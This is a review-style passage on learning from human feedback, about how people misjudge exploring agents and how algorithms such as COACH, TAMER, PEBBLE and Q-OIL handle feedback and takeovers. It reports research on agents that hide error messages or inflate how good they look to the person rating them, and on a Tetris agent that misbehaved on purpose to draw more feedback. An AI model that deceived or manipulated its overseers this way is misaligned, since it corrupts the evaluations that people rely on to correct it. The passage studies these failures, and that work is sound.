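Suppose a labeller judges the delivery robot through a camera that covers corridor A but not corridor B. A trip through B takes twenty seconds and is worth 8, while a trip through A takes forty and is worth 6. When the robot goes through B, the labeller sees an empty screen and thinks the robot is equally likely to have delivered the parcel, worth 8, or stood idle, worth 0. The labeller therefore values the trip at 4 and prefers A.

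Lang and colleagues call the true return $G$ and the return the person believes in $G_{\text{obs}}$. They define two errors:

$$E^{+}=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^{-}=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^{+}$ is how far the person overestimates the behaviour, and $E^{-}$ is how far they underestimate it. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation than the best policy but also earns a lower true return. The robot that learns to use A shows overjustification because its underestimation falls from 4 to 0 while its return falls from 8 to 6. It loses 2 points per trip by staying on camera. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

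The other failure is deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the best policy and the person overestimates it more. Suppose the robot could drive down A without a parcel, which takes only thirty seconds, and the camera cannot show whether it is carrying one. The trip looks worth 7 but is really worth −3. Overestimation rises from 0 to 10, and the apparent return rises from 4 to 7. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. (This empty trip also counts as overjustification, since it removes the underestimation and lowers the true return.)

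They prove that if training picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must show at least one of these failures. For every run,

$$G_{\text{obs}}-G=E^{+}-E^{-}$$

The chosen policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy and a lower true return, so the left side must be larger on average, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, and that training finds a policy that is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$.

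Lang and colleagues also ran small experiments in which an agent installed software and a simulated person read the log. In one task, the agent could hide error messages, and it learned to do so if the person was not suspicious enough. In another, a successful installation normally left no message. If the person doubted that silence meant success, the agent learned to print a long log, even though the person disliked long logs. Standard training missed the best policy in all four settings they compared, while a version that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three. Using that version requires knowing what the person believes, and even then the labels may not be enough to determine what the person wants.

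That research was not about exploration, but a clip that stops one metre into corridor B hides the far end just as the camera does. Overjustification could also discourage an agent from correcting its own mistakes. Suppose the robot has gone a short way down a wrong corridor. Turning back loses 0.4 points, while driving on and going round loses 3. If labellers take off another 3 points for turning back because it looks like confusion, the robot will learn to drive on. It will look decisive but lose 2.6 points more each time than if it had turned back. Nobody has tested this prediction with people.

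Lang and colleagues show that if a person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, the apparent and true returns would agree on average, even if the person saw nothing. They call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that knowing how the agent chooses its actions could help labellers make up for some of what a clip leaves out.

### When the agent stops producing the clips it needs

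Once a penalty has entered the reward model, it can also change which clips labellers see next. Go back to the exploratory trip that is really 1 unit better and that the reward model puts 1 unit worse. Let this be the value of corridor B relative to A, and let the robot choose by the Boltzmann rule:

| Temperature | Trips through B with the true reward | Trips through B with the learned reward | Random pairs of trips that compare B with A |
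|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 4% |

The last column uses the learned reward. As the programmer lowers the temperature, the robot all but stops visiting B, and labellers seldom get another chance to compare the two corridors. The error can then protect itself from correction. The evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
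| People mark down behaviour that looks aimless or clumsy | Shown with people for curious robots by Walker and colleagues; suggested for clips by *Residual Reward Models* |
| The reward model takes over a consistent penalty | Proved for idealised labellers by Lang and colleagues |
| The agent avoids what the reward model penalises | Shown in simulation, including the gridworld of Dandekar and colleagues |
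| The agent visits fewer kinds of situation | Shown in simulation by *SENIOR*, but not for a mistaken penalty on exploration |
| Labellers see fewer clips that could correct the error, so it lasts | Argued only |

In *SENIOR*, the agent used learned preferences to decide where to explore. On a door-lock task, its exploration soon concentrated around the lock, while exploration under a comparison method did not. This focus is useful if the preferences are right, but the same mechanism should steer the agent away from the lock if labellers have wrongly marked down the area around it.

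The last step in the table also assumes that new clips of B change the labellers' minds, for instance by showing the robot reach the far end or drive through smoothly. If labellers keep taking 2 units off every trip through B, more clips will only reinforce the mistake. The loop is harmful because it prevents the clips that could change their minds from ever being made.

PEBBLE partly guards against this with an initial phase that ends before labelling starts. During this phase, PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips are varied whatever the labellers like. But the phase cannot stop a later penalty from narrowing the agent's behaviour.

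### Old clips or recent ones?

An algorithm that keeps old clips could still show labellers corridor B after the robot has stopped going there. Many algorithms choose clips from a large store of past behaviour. They often select pairs on which several reward models disagree, since labels for those pairs should be especially informative. Lee and colleagues found that this method worked better than random choice on the four-legged walker.

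Hu and colleagues studied a simple navigation task in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal and the algorithm could ask for only eight comparisons. Whether it chose them at random or by disagreement, the algorithm often picked movements that the current policy would hardly ever make. The labels may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent with its next decisions. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment.

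As a remedy, Hu and colleagues draw clips only from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. They combined this with more training on recent experience and with shorter excerpts cut from each labelled clip. On a simulated walking task with 100 labels, the average score rose from 389 with PEBBLE to 803, compared with 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. On other tasks the gain was smaller, and results varied considerably between runs. In separate tests, changing only the choice of clips also clearly improved performance. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store again.

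Exploration can mean an agent trying new situations or an algorithm searching old clips for questions to ask. The agent's exploration helped, and removing the part of the learning rule that encourages it hurt performance. Asking about a wide range of old clips wasted labels.

This advice depends on the labels being right. The main experiments used a programmed labeller that never made a mistake, so there was no false belief for an old clip to correct. If a labeller has wrongly penalised B, recent clips will mostly show A, so the reward model will become more accurate about A and learn nothing new about B. Hu and colleagues' bound on the agent's errors in estimating returns has the same limitation, because it averages those errors over the situations the current policy visits.

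Keeping some old clips of B in the mix would preserve a chance of correction, but with the drawback that Hu and colleagues measured. It would also show labellers more of the behaviour they tend to misread. Choosing clips on which reward models disagree could have the same effect, since the models are likely to disagree about rare behaviour. The extra exposure could correct the error or reinforce it, depending on what the clips show, and simulations with perfect labellers can't determine which.

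### The missing experiment

The obvious test would be to train agents that explore by different amounts, collect people's preferences about their behaviour, and measure the resulting policies with exploration switched off. No preprint posted since 2025 seems to report such an experiment.

Several studies come close to answering this question. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of clips. The researchers fitted five reward models to each person's ratings and trained a separate agent on each model. With the paper's own method, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. This is some evidence that ordinary human errors do not always ruin a policy. But the study did not vary exploration, and because the clips were fixed in advance, an agent that learned to avoid something could not change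 what people saw next.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the way people compared clips instead. Ten participants used both an interface for exploring and comparing groups of behaviours and an ordinary one that showed two clips at a time. Policies trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 with the ordinary one, though the paper does not claim statistical significance for so small a sample. All ten had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, so they were among the people least likely to mistake exploration for a fault.

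## Should an agent explore while people are judging it?

If people misjudge exploration, a designer could hide it from them. Some agents always take the greedy action in front of the trainer, so the trainer can change their behavior only by disapproving of it.

### Leaving exploration to the trainer

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) explains that every TAMER agent until then had acted greedily, because a trainer can make the agent try something else by punishing an action. A trainer could move the delivery robot from the loading bay to corridor A with a few disapprovals, without the robot ever making a random turn.

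Not exploring probably works better in Tetris, where Knox and Stone first tested TAMER, than it would for a robot that faces the same junction every morning. The Tetris agent predicts the trainer's feedback from 46 features of where a piece lands, so a single rating changes its predictions for many other placements. New pieces also keep producing new boards, which give the agent much of the variety it would otherwise have to explore to get.

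Deep COACH, the algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, also acts greedily, but does so to make the agent easier to judge. Its policy is a neural network that gives each movement a probability. Picking at random from those probabilities would produce mixed sequences of movements that a trainer would find hard to rate, so the agent always makes the most probable movement.

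This conflicts with the theory behind the algorithm. Deep COACH stores past actions and learns from them repeatedly, weighting each one by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose the robot's policy gave A 40%, B 35% and the loading bay 25%. If the robot had drawn its turns at random from these probabilities, A would appear most often, and dividing by the old probabilities would correct for that. But a greedy robot takes A every time. The algorithm still divides by 0.4, although the robot was certain to take A, and no weighting can supply feedback on turns the robot never took. The paper acknowledges that the theory requires random sampling, but treats it as a bigger problem if trainers cannot interpret the robot's behaviour.

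Deep COACH also keeps the agent responsive by pushing the policy towards more even probabilities. With a learning rate of 0.5, one disapproval (−1) lowers the probability of A from 40% to about 30% and raises that of B to 42%, so the robot takes B next time. If the policy had drifted to 98% for A and 1% for each of the others, one disapproval would lower A only to 97.97%, and the trainer would need to give about seventy more before the robot tried anything else. The paper reports that ordinary COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action in this way. Feedback can therefore still change a Deep COACH agent's behaviour quickly, but the trainer sees only the action that is currently most probable.

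In the video game Minecraft, the agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than a hundred feedback signals. The only trainers were two of the paper's authors. The experiments compared Deep COACH with two other algorithms, but not with a version that sampled its actions, so they don't show how much choosing actions greedily helped.

An agent that hides its exploration can miss a good action that neither it nor the trainer thinks to try. Disapproval prompts a new action only when the trainer is dissatisfied with what the agent already does.

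A greedy agent also loses a protection against misplaced praise. In the earlier example, the COACH trainer wrongly praised A, but this did no lasting harm because the robot also visited B and received more praise there. A greedy robot that has settled on A never visits B, so it never receives the praise that would correct the mistake.

People may also be more open to alternative strategies than designers expect. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, found that feedback from 26 people trained a better Pac-Man agent than feedback from a program that judged moves by one winning strategy. They suggest this might be because people did not discourage the agent from exploring other ways to win.

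### Tetris agents that misbehaved on purpose

Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could benefit from letting its trainer see worse actions. They expected that playing worse when feedback became rare would prompt the trainer to give more, and that the agent would learn more from the extra feedback.

They randomly assigned students to three groups:

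| Group | How the agent placed pieces | People | People in the later analysis of successful trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always chose the highest predicted score | 19 | 16 |
| Reactive | Played worse when its own trainer's feedback became rare | 30 | 10 |
| Yoked | Played worse when a matched trainer's feedback became rare | 30 | 10 |

The yoked agents misbehaved according to feedback from someone in the reactive group. This let the researchers separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that followed the trainer's own silence.

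The reactive agent tracked how much feedback it was getting, giving most weight to the last few pieces. If a trainer had responded to every piece and then skipped one, this measure fell from 1 to 0.2. The agent then chose at random among five placements: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down its ranking, the middle one and the worst. The less feedback it had received, the more likely it was to pick a bad placement, so a trainer who looked away briefly could come back to an obvious mistake.

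To measure what each agent had learned, Knox and colleagues tested it at regular intervals over 20 games in which it always acted greedily. The greedy group's agents cleared significantly more lines than the reactive group's (p = 0.015) and the yoked group's (p = 0.024). The amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines, since a bad placement is hard to notice when the agent's best placements are also bad. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave the most feedback, but its lead over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Learned performance no longer differed significantly between groups, though they rightly treated this as weak evidence because they had selected people by performance.

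That selection also weakens the finding about feedback. Reactive and yoked trainers stayed in the analysis only if both they and their matched partners succeeded. If 58% of the people in these groups succeeded independently of each other, only a third of the pairs would remain, so the small number of remaining trainers does not show that two thirds failed. But everyone left in the reactive group had trained a good agent despite its misbehaviour, and such people may give more feedback anyway. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) summarises the experiment as showing that misbehaviour brought more feedback but worse performance. The data support the claim about performance better than the claim about feedback.

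This is close to the missing experiment described earlier, except that it used live feedback instead of preference comparisons. The agents that had deviated from their greedy actions did worse.

However, people's judgement may not be the reason. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor placements taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when they needed to tell the best from the second-best. The prediction model was also simple, so fitting the poor placements more closely could have made it less accurate about good ones. Alternatively, the misbehaviour may have frustrated trainers and made their feedback worse.

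To separate these explanations, they propose keeping every placement the agents made, replacing the human feedback with ratings from one fixed rule, and training the agents again. The placements would be the cause if the misbehaving agents still did worse, and the human feedback would be the cause if the difference disappeared. They did not run this test, and without it the experiment cannot show that people misjudged anything.

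The reactive agent made bad moves to change its trainer's behaviour. Knox and colleagues argue that such actions are neither exploration nor exploitation, even if the agent happens to learn from them. They also caution that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, because the extra feedback takes human effort. Competition may be a better way to hold a trainer's attention. Li and colleagues report that in their earlier research, trainers gave more feedback and trained better agents when the agent told them how it compared with other people's agents.

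### Do people judge differently when they think they are teaching?

A live trainer knows that the agent will learn from each signal, while a labeller may see only a recording. In another Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether believing that the agent is learning from them affects the feedback people give. Everyone in the experiment trained a live agent, but the researchers told 27 people that it was learning from them and the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent.

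The researchers thought teachers might pay closer attention, or might stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well. Across 720 placements, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned to play. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data fit "no difference" more than four times better than a range of possible differences, for both the amount of feedback and final performance.

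The result suggests that we can learn something about people who rate recordings by studying live trainers. But both groups in this study pressed the same keys while watching the same kind of continuous play, whereas labellers usually compare short clips. The agents also acted greedily, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers and critics would react to exploration in the same way.

People change how they teach in response to what a robot appears to be doing. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 robot-teaching papers. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script or ignored its teacher's corrections, but its gaze and movements made it seem responsive. The teachers exaggerated their actions, altered their demonstrations and adjusted their timing, although the robot learned nothing from this. A greedy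 agent that never visibly hesitates could similarly mislead a teacher, because if its policy gives A 40% and B 35%, it will always choose A, which looks like a settled habit.

Button presses also miss some of people's reactions. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had people teach a humanoid robot a dance and analysed the teachers' gestures during the robot's correct and incorrect attempts. A similar study of exploration could help distinguish a trainer who accepts an odd action from one who hasn't noticed it.

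### When a person can take over

In some kinds of training, a person can take control of the robot, steer it for a while and then hand control back. The delivery robot may still finish its trip and find out what is at the other end of corridor B after getting a low rating for entering it, but if the person takes over after one metre and drives it back to A, it never finds out whether that route would have worked.

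Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compare several ways of learning from takeovers, including their own. Applied to this trip, four of the methods would work roughly as follows:

| Method | What it does with a takeover | Likely lesson from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | Turn back towards A |
| RLIF | Gives a negative reward to the states just before the takeover | Avoid the entrance to B |
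| HIL | Adds the person's actions to the robot's ordinary experience | A leads to a delivery; nothing new about the rest of B |
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus for the person's actions | Try turning back, but with no penalty for having entered B |

None of these methods can recover the rest of the trip, but they differ in how much they penalize a trial that ends in a takeover. RLIF's penalty makes sense if people take over only when something has gone wrong, but if they mistook exploration for an error, the penalty does the same damage as mistaken disapproval.

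Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people take over by having eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained a separate reference agent on each task and used its estimates to judge every moment of the 24 training runs.

People tended to take over when the robot's recent progress was small or negative. Progress here is $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, the change in the reference agent's value over the last $k$ steps. The robot's latest action was, on average, about as good just before a takeover as at other times.

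This is partly good news for exploration, since it suggests that people will often tolerate a single odd movement. But they tend to step in when they see no progress, and the delivery robot makes no visible progress when it edges into B, stops and turns round. The study's procedure was for people to take over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers gave them those criteria, the instructions may explain part of the pattern.

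Teegavarapu and colleagues used the pattern to build a simulated supervisor that takes over more often when progress stalls. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a supervisor that reacted to bad individual actions. But only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were correct, so stalled progress leaves much of people's timing unexplained.

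The people's corrections were also less helpful than one might expect. On average, the actions they chose implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations that people had recorded separately. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success. Across participants and tasks, the person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections. (These figures depend on the reference agent's estimates, which may undervalue a sound approach that the agent never learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.)

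### How Q-OIL keeps exploring

Because corrections are unreliable, Q-OIL treats them as suggestions about where to explore. It gives a small bonus $b$ to each action that the person takes during a takeover, and keeps two estimates of every action's value:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

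The arrows mean that training moves the left side towards the right. $\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}]$ is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The first estimate uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current action but uses the first estimate for the value of everything afterwards. The robot uses the second estimate to help choose its actions.

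Q-OIL needs two estimates because a bonus in a single estimate would spread to the actions that led to the takeover. Suppose $b=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$, the takeover lasts ten steps, and the robot has since learned to make the same ten moves itself. A single estimate would credit those moves with about 3.3 in bonuses alone, and the action just before them with about 2.9. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, getting stuck would look better than succeeding. Q-OIL gives the action before the takeover no share of the bonus.

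In a navigation test on a 20-by-20 grid, a single estimate spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With separate estimates, it learned to reach the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one estimate got worse as the bonus increased.

As the robot improves and people take over less, bonuses make up a smaller share of its experience and the two estimates converge. This depends on takeovers becoming rare. If a colleague drives the robot out of B every time it goes in, the bonus for turning back will persist. Q-OIL also has a term that encourages the robot to imitate past corrections, and that term's weight does not shrink over time.

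Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer takeovers than the established methods. HIL and RLIF failed to learn within the training time allowed. HG-DAgger made some progress but relied too heavily on copying imperfect corrections.

They also trained a physical arm on three tasks, such as putting a pen in a bowl, with one supervisor. They report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

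In two further tests, they trained a two-armed robot that already had some skill. They compared Q-OIL with a method that is identical except that it has no bonus:

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Time under human control (Q-OIL / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 | 18% / 25% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 | 11% / 24% |

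With so few attempts, the difference in the coffee task could easily be chance. The bottle result is too large for that, but it appears to come from one training run per method, and another run might have turned out differently.

These results support using corrections as a guide instead of copying them or treating each takeover as proof of a mistake. They do not show whether the supervisors cut short trials that would have succeeded. Researchers could test this in simulation by saving the robot's state at each takeover, letting the robot continue alone in a copy of the scene, and counting how often it finishes the task.

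### Choosing when to explore

A robot could also explore when its supervisor is busy. The delivery robot might try corridor B at night and show people only what it learned. This would protect its trials from hasty ratings and takeovers, but nobody would be there to stop it if it approached the open stairwell.

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) recommends the opposite schedule for safety reasons, with the agent exploring while someone is watching. Its example is a household robot that tries better ways to put away cups and may leave broken glass all over the kitchen if nobody is watching.

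Their method, AMPS, divides the actions in each situation into those the teacher has not yet seen and those with more approvals than disapprovals. While someone is watching, the robot gives priority to an unseen action half the time and to an approved one the other half. When it is alone, it chooses only approved actions if it has any. If the set it needs is empty, it considers every action and combines its own estimates with a score based on past feedback:

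$$P_{\text{good}}(a)=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

$\Delta$ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and $C$ is the assumed chance that feedback is correct, which the researchers set at 0.9. One approval gives a score of 0.9, and one disapproval gives 0.1.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested AMPS on a simulated robot that pushed a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. When a simulated teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, AMPS collected 44% more reward than the same learning method without the schedule. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the attempts and to 6% when it watched all of them.

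A test with a physical robot and ten people was inconclusive. The two methods performed similarly while the people were present. When the researchers continued the training in simulation, AMPS did better on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085).

The simulated teacher never misjudged a move, and the human participants' feedback closely matched it. Pushing a cup one square towards a marked goal is easy to judge, especially as the robot announced each direction in advance. A first step into corridor B is much harder to judge, and under AMPS a mistaken judgement could last. Suppose the teacher has approved A but disapproves of B after seeing the robot's first metre. When alone, the robot will not enter B at that junction, because B is now neither unseen nor approved. It can still choose B while someone is watching, but only 10% of the time if its own estimates rate the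 corridors equally and it considers just those two. A second approval of A and a second disapproval of B would reduce that to about 1%.

In Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, the robot asks for attention when it knows no approved action for its current situation. It waits a set number of actions between requests so that people can do other work. Twelve people taught a robot to sort cups by colour while also copying lists of words by hand. They used three versions for twelve robot actions each:

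| Version | Average number of actions given feedback | Average number of words copied |
|---|---|---|
| People chose when to watch | 5.8 | 77 |
| Robot asked at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| Robot asked when it knew no approved action | 3.0 | 136 |

The differences between the last version and each of the others were statistically significant. The researchers then continued the training in simulation and found no significant difference in learning, though twelve actions may have been too few to produce one.

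Asking for attention suits exploration in one respect, because the person arrives when the robot lacks an approved action. But the robot stops asking about a situation as soon as one action there has more approvals than disapprovals. After a single approval for corridor A, it would not call anyone over to watch it try B.

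## Can people be helped to recognise exploration?

A designer can also leave the agent's actions unchanged and tell people more about them. The delivery robot would still enter corridor B, stop and turn back, but a light, a glance or a line of text on a screen would give onlookers some idea of why. Hilpert and colleagues designed a signal of this kind and tested it in simulation. Other researchers have shown different signals to human teachers and measured how they taught.

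### A signal for hidden learning

Hilpert and colleagues call their signal Insight. They designed it to correct the three misreadings they had found in people's answers, above all the belief that an exploring robot isn't learning. It works like a person's "Aha!" moment, showing that the robot has learned something even if its behaviour hasn't changed yet. They calculate it from the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the return the robot expected from an action and its revised estimate one step later:

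$$\delta=\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]-Q(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the robot takes in the next state, $s'$. The cleaning robot's learning rule corrects each estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of this error, but uses the best next action instead. If $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$, Insight is the average size of the last $N$ errors, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{Insight}_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_{t-i}|$$

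The sign doesn't matter here because the robot can learn as much from a bad surprise as from a good one. Averaging over several steps keeps the signal from appearing and vanishing too quickly for people to notice.

Take the earlier robot that reaches an exit worth 1 by the same ten-step route every time. All its estimates start at zero, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$. With $N=5$, the errors on the last five steps give the value of Insight just after the robot arrives:

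| Arrival | Fifth-last step | Fourth-last | Third-last | Second-last | Last step | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 11th | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 21st | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 51st | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When the robot first reaches the exit, its only prediction error occurs there. On later trips it predicts the exit well, and the largest errors move back along the route as the earlier steps gain value. The robot moves identically on all these trips, so nobody could see this change without the signal.

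Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight in their simulation of the cleaning task, on the same eight-by-eight grid. The robot earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. They ran 300 episodes with each of five random seeds and averaged the errors over five steps.

Early in training, the signal spiked immediately at every reward or collision, and larger rewards produced larger spikes. Once the robot had found a good route, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start, as in the table. The signal continued in shrinking waves after the robot's rewards had levelled off. In the last hundred episodes it faded across most of the grid but remained high at the vases.

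Collisions produced by far the highest average signal, so the trainer would see the strongest sign of learning when the robot broke a vase. This happened because the robot learned to avoid vases before it had learned to predict the damage accurately. With $\alpha=0.1$, thirty visits to the exit reduce the error there to about 0.04. After only three collisions with a vase from one side, the next collision from that side still causes an error of about 0.73 (ignoring the value of whatever comes next).

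This study was a simulation and did not test whether trainers judge a robot more accurately when they can see the signal. Hilpert and colleagues leave that to future experiments. They also warn that people may overestimate a robot that seems to have feelings, and that a designer could use such signals to manipulate teachers into giving more feedback.

Insight also doesn't show which actions are exploratory. If the robot already predicts the cost of a metre of corridor B correctly, a random turn into B adds nothing to the signal. But a routine trip down corridor A can add a lot if someone has left a trolley in the way.

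### Large errors with nothing left to learn

Suppose corridor A has a door that is equally likely to be open or shut on each visit. The robot earns 1 if the door is open and loses 1 if it is shut, and nothing the robot can observe predicts which. The average reward is 0, so once the robot's estimate is 0, it has nothing more to learn about the door, but every visit still produces an error of 1 or −1.

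With a fixed learning rate, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0, and the average size of the error stays at 1. If the robot meets such a door on one step in five, Insight will stay at about 0.2 for as long as the robot runs, which is the value it had in the table when the robot first found the exit. A trainer could mistake a robot that has finished learning for one that keeps making discoveries. The simulation could not reveal this problem because the rewards in the cleaning task were fixed.

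Keeping the signs of the errors would help with the door, because the positive and negative errors would cancel over many visits. But the errors from finding dirt and breaking a vase would also partly cancel, even though the robot learns from both. Another option is to show how much the average error has fallen. This would correctly show no progress at the door, but in the table the average falls only from 0.20 to 0.17 over the first 21 arrivals, so a trainer would see little change when people are most likely to think the robot isn't learning.

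The signal can also be low when the robot still has a lot to learn. If the robot always takes corridor A, its errors eventually disappear, even though it still undervalues B. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that further teaching helps little once the signal has dropped and the robot is behaving as desired. A trainer satisfied with A would then stop, and the robot would never find the shortcut.

### Where a robot looks before it acts

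In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) measured how people teach a robot that shows its uncertainty. In an online game, players taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could reward or punish Sophie, or click on an object to suggest using it next.

Thomaz had added this second channel after an earlier experiment in which players could only give rewards. Of the 18 players, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz assumed they meant this as a hint about what to do next, but an agent that treats every reward as a judgement would credit the reward to its last action. According to *Sophie’s Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's project page about the game, players also changed how they gave rewards as they revised their ideas about the agent.

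In one version of the game, Sophie looked at objects before acting. The program found all the actions whose estimated returns were close to the highest, and Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each. A single look meant that one action was clearly ahead, while four looks meant that four were nearly tied. The delivery robot could likewise look down A and then B before turning, so that someone watching would know it had considered both.

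Thomaz compared players of this version with players whose Sophie did not look around. The reported test implies 53 players in total. With gaze, the share of suggestions that players gave when Sophie had three or more options rose from 36% to 48%, and the share when she had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. These groups overlap, because both include the cases with exactly three options. Subtracting the overlap gives a clearer picture:

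| Options Sophie was considering | Share of suggestions without gaze | Share with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 64% | 52% |
| Exactly three | 21% | 27% |
| More than three | 15% | 21% |

Both original differences were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. Players gave more of their help when Sophie was uncertain, which is when help is most useful.

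However, the looks also gave players more time to respond when Sophie was uncertain. With four options, she paused for four seconds before acting, whereas without gaze the pause was always the same length. The extra time could explain some or all of the shift. A version with equally long pauses but no gaze would show how much the gaze itself contributed. The comparison also measured when people made suggestions, not whether they judged her actions more accurately.

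Thomaz went further with Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. When Leonardo met something new, it briefly looked surprised. When it practised something it already knew, it looked focused, then happy or sad depending on how the attempt went. An earlier design continuously displayed the robot's overall emotional state, but its face stayed close to neutral nearly all the time, so Thomaz switched to expressions lasting two or three seconds. Insight could have the same problem, since it is also an average and barely changes over the first 21 arrivals in the table.

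In an experiment with 21 people, Thomaz found that Leonardo's nonverbal cues, including nods, shrugs and looking where a person pointed, significantly improved a session in which people taught it the names of buttons and had it switch them on. The cues helped with mistakes caused by misheard speech and missed gestures, so this is evidence that cues can clear up misunderstandings, but not that they help people recognise exploration.

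People may not understand a cue unless someone explains it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied learners that showed how they predicted their teacher would sort objects. As the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated a bin, moving more slowly if its prediction was less certain. They tested the cues with 87 people teaching a virtual character online, and then with a physical robot that looked at its chosen bin. The cues could improve the learner's accuracy and teachers' estimates of what it had learned. With the physical robot, the effects were stronger when the researchers had told people what its gaze meant. Without that explanation, some people thought the robot was acknowledging their action or looking around for practical reasons.

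Huang and colleagues also simulated ideal teachers. Some of the learners began with a wrong guess about the sorting rules, and others could never learn the rules, for instance because they could not detect a relevant feature. The cues improved the choice of examples only for learners with a wrong guess. For learners who could never learn the rules, the cues helped the teacher notice that learning had stalled. Without cues, teachers greatly overestimated these learners. Labellers need a similar warning about faults that will remain after training, and telling them that exploration is temporary would not provide it.

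### More feedback, but not better Tetris

Showing an agent's uncertainty can get people to give more feedback without producing a better agent. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, recruited 70 people over the internet to train Tetris agents and analysed the 51 who trained properly. They could train as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, another saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw neither. The researchers then tested the trained agents without further feedback:

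| Chart | People | Pieces placed during training | Feedback signals | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Baseline | Baseline | 927 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | 274% more | 390% more | 645 |
| Agent's performance | 16 | 565% more | 165% more | 1,242 |

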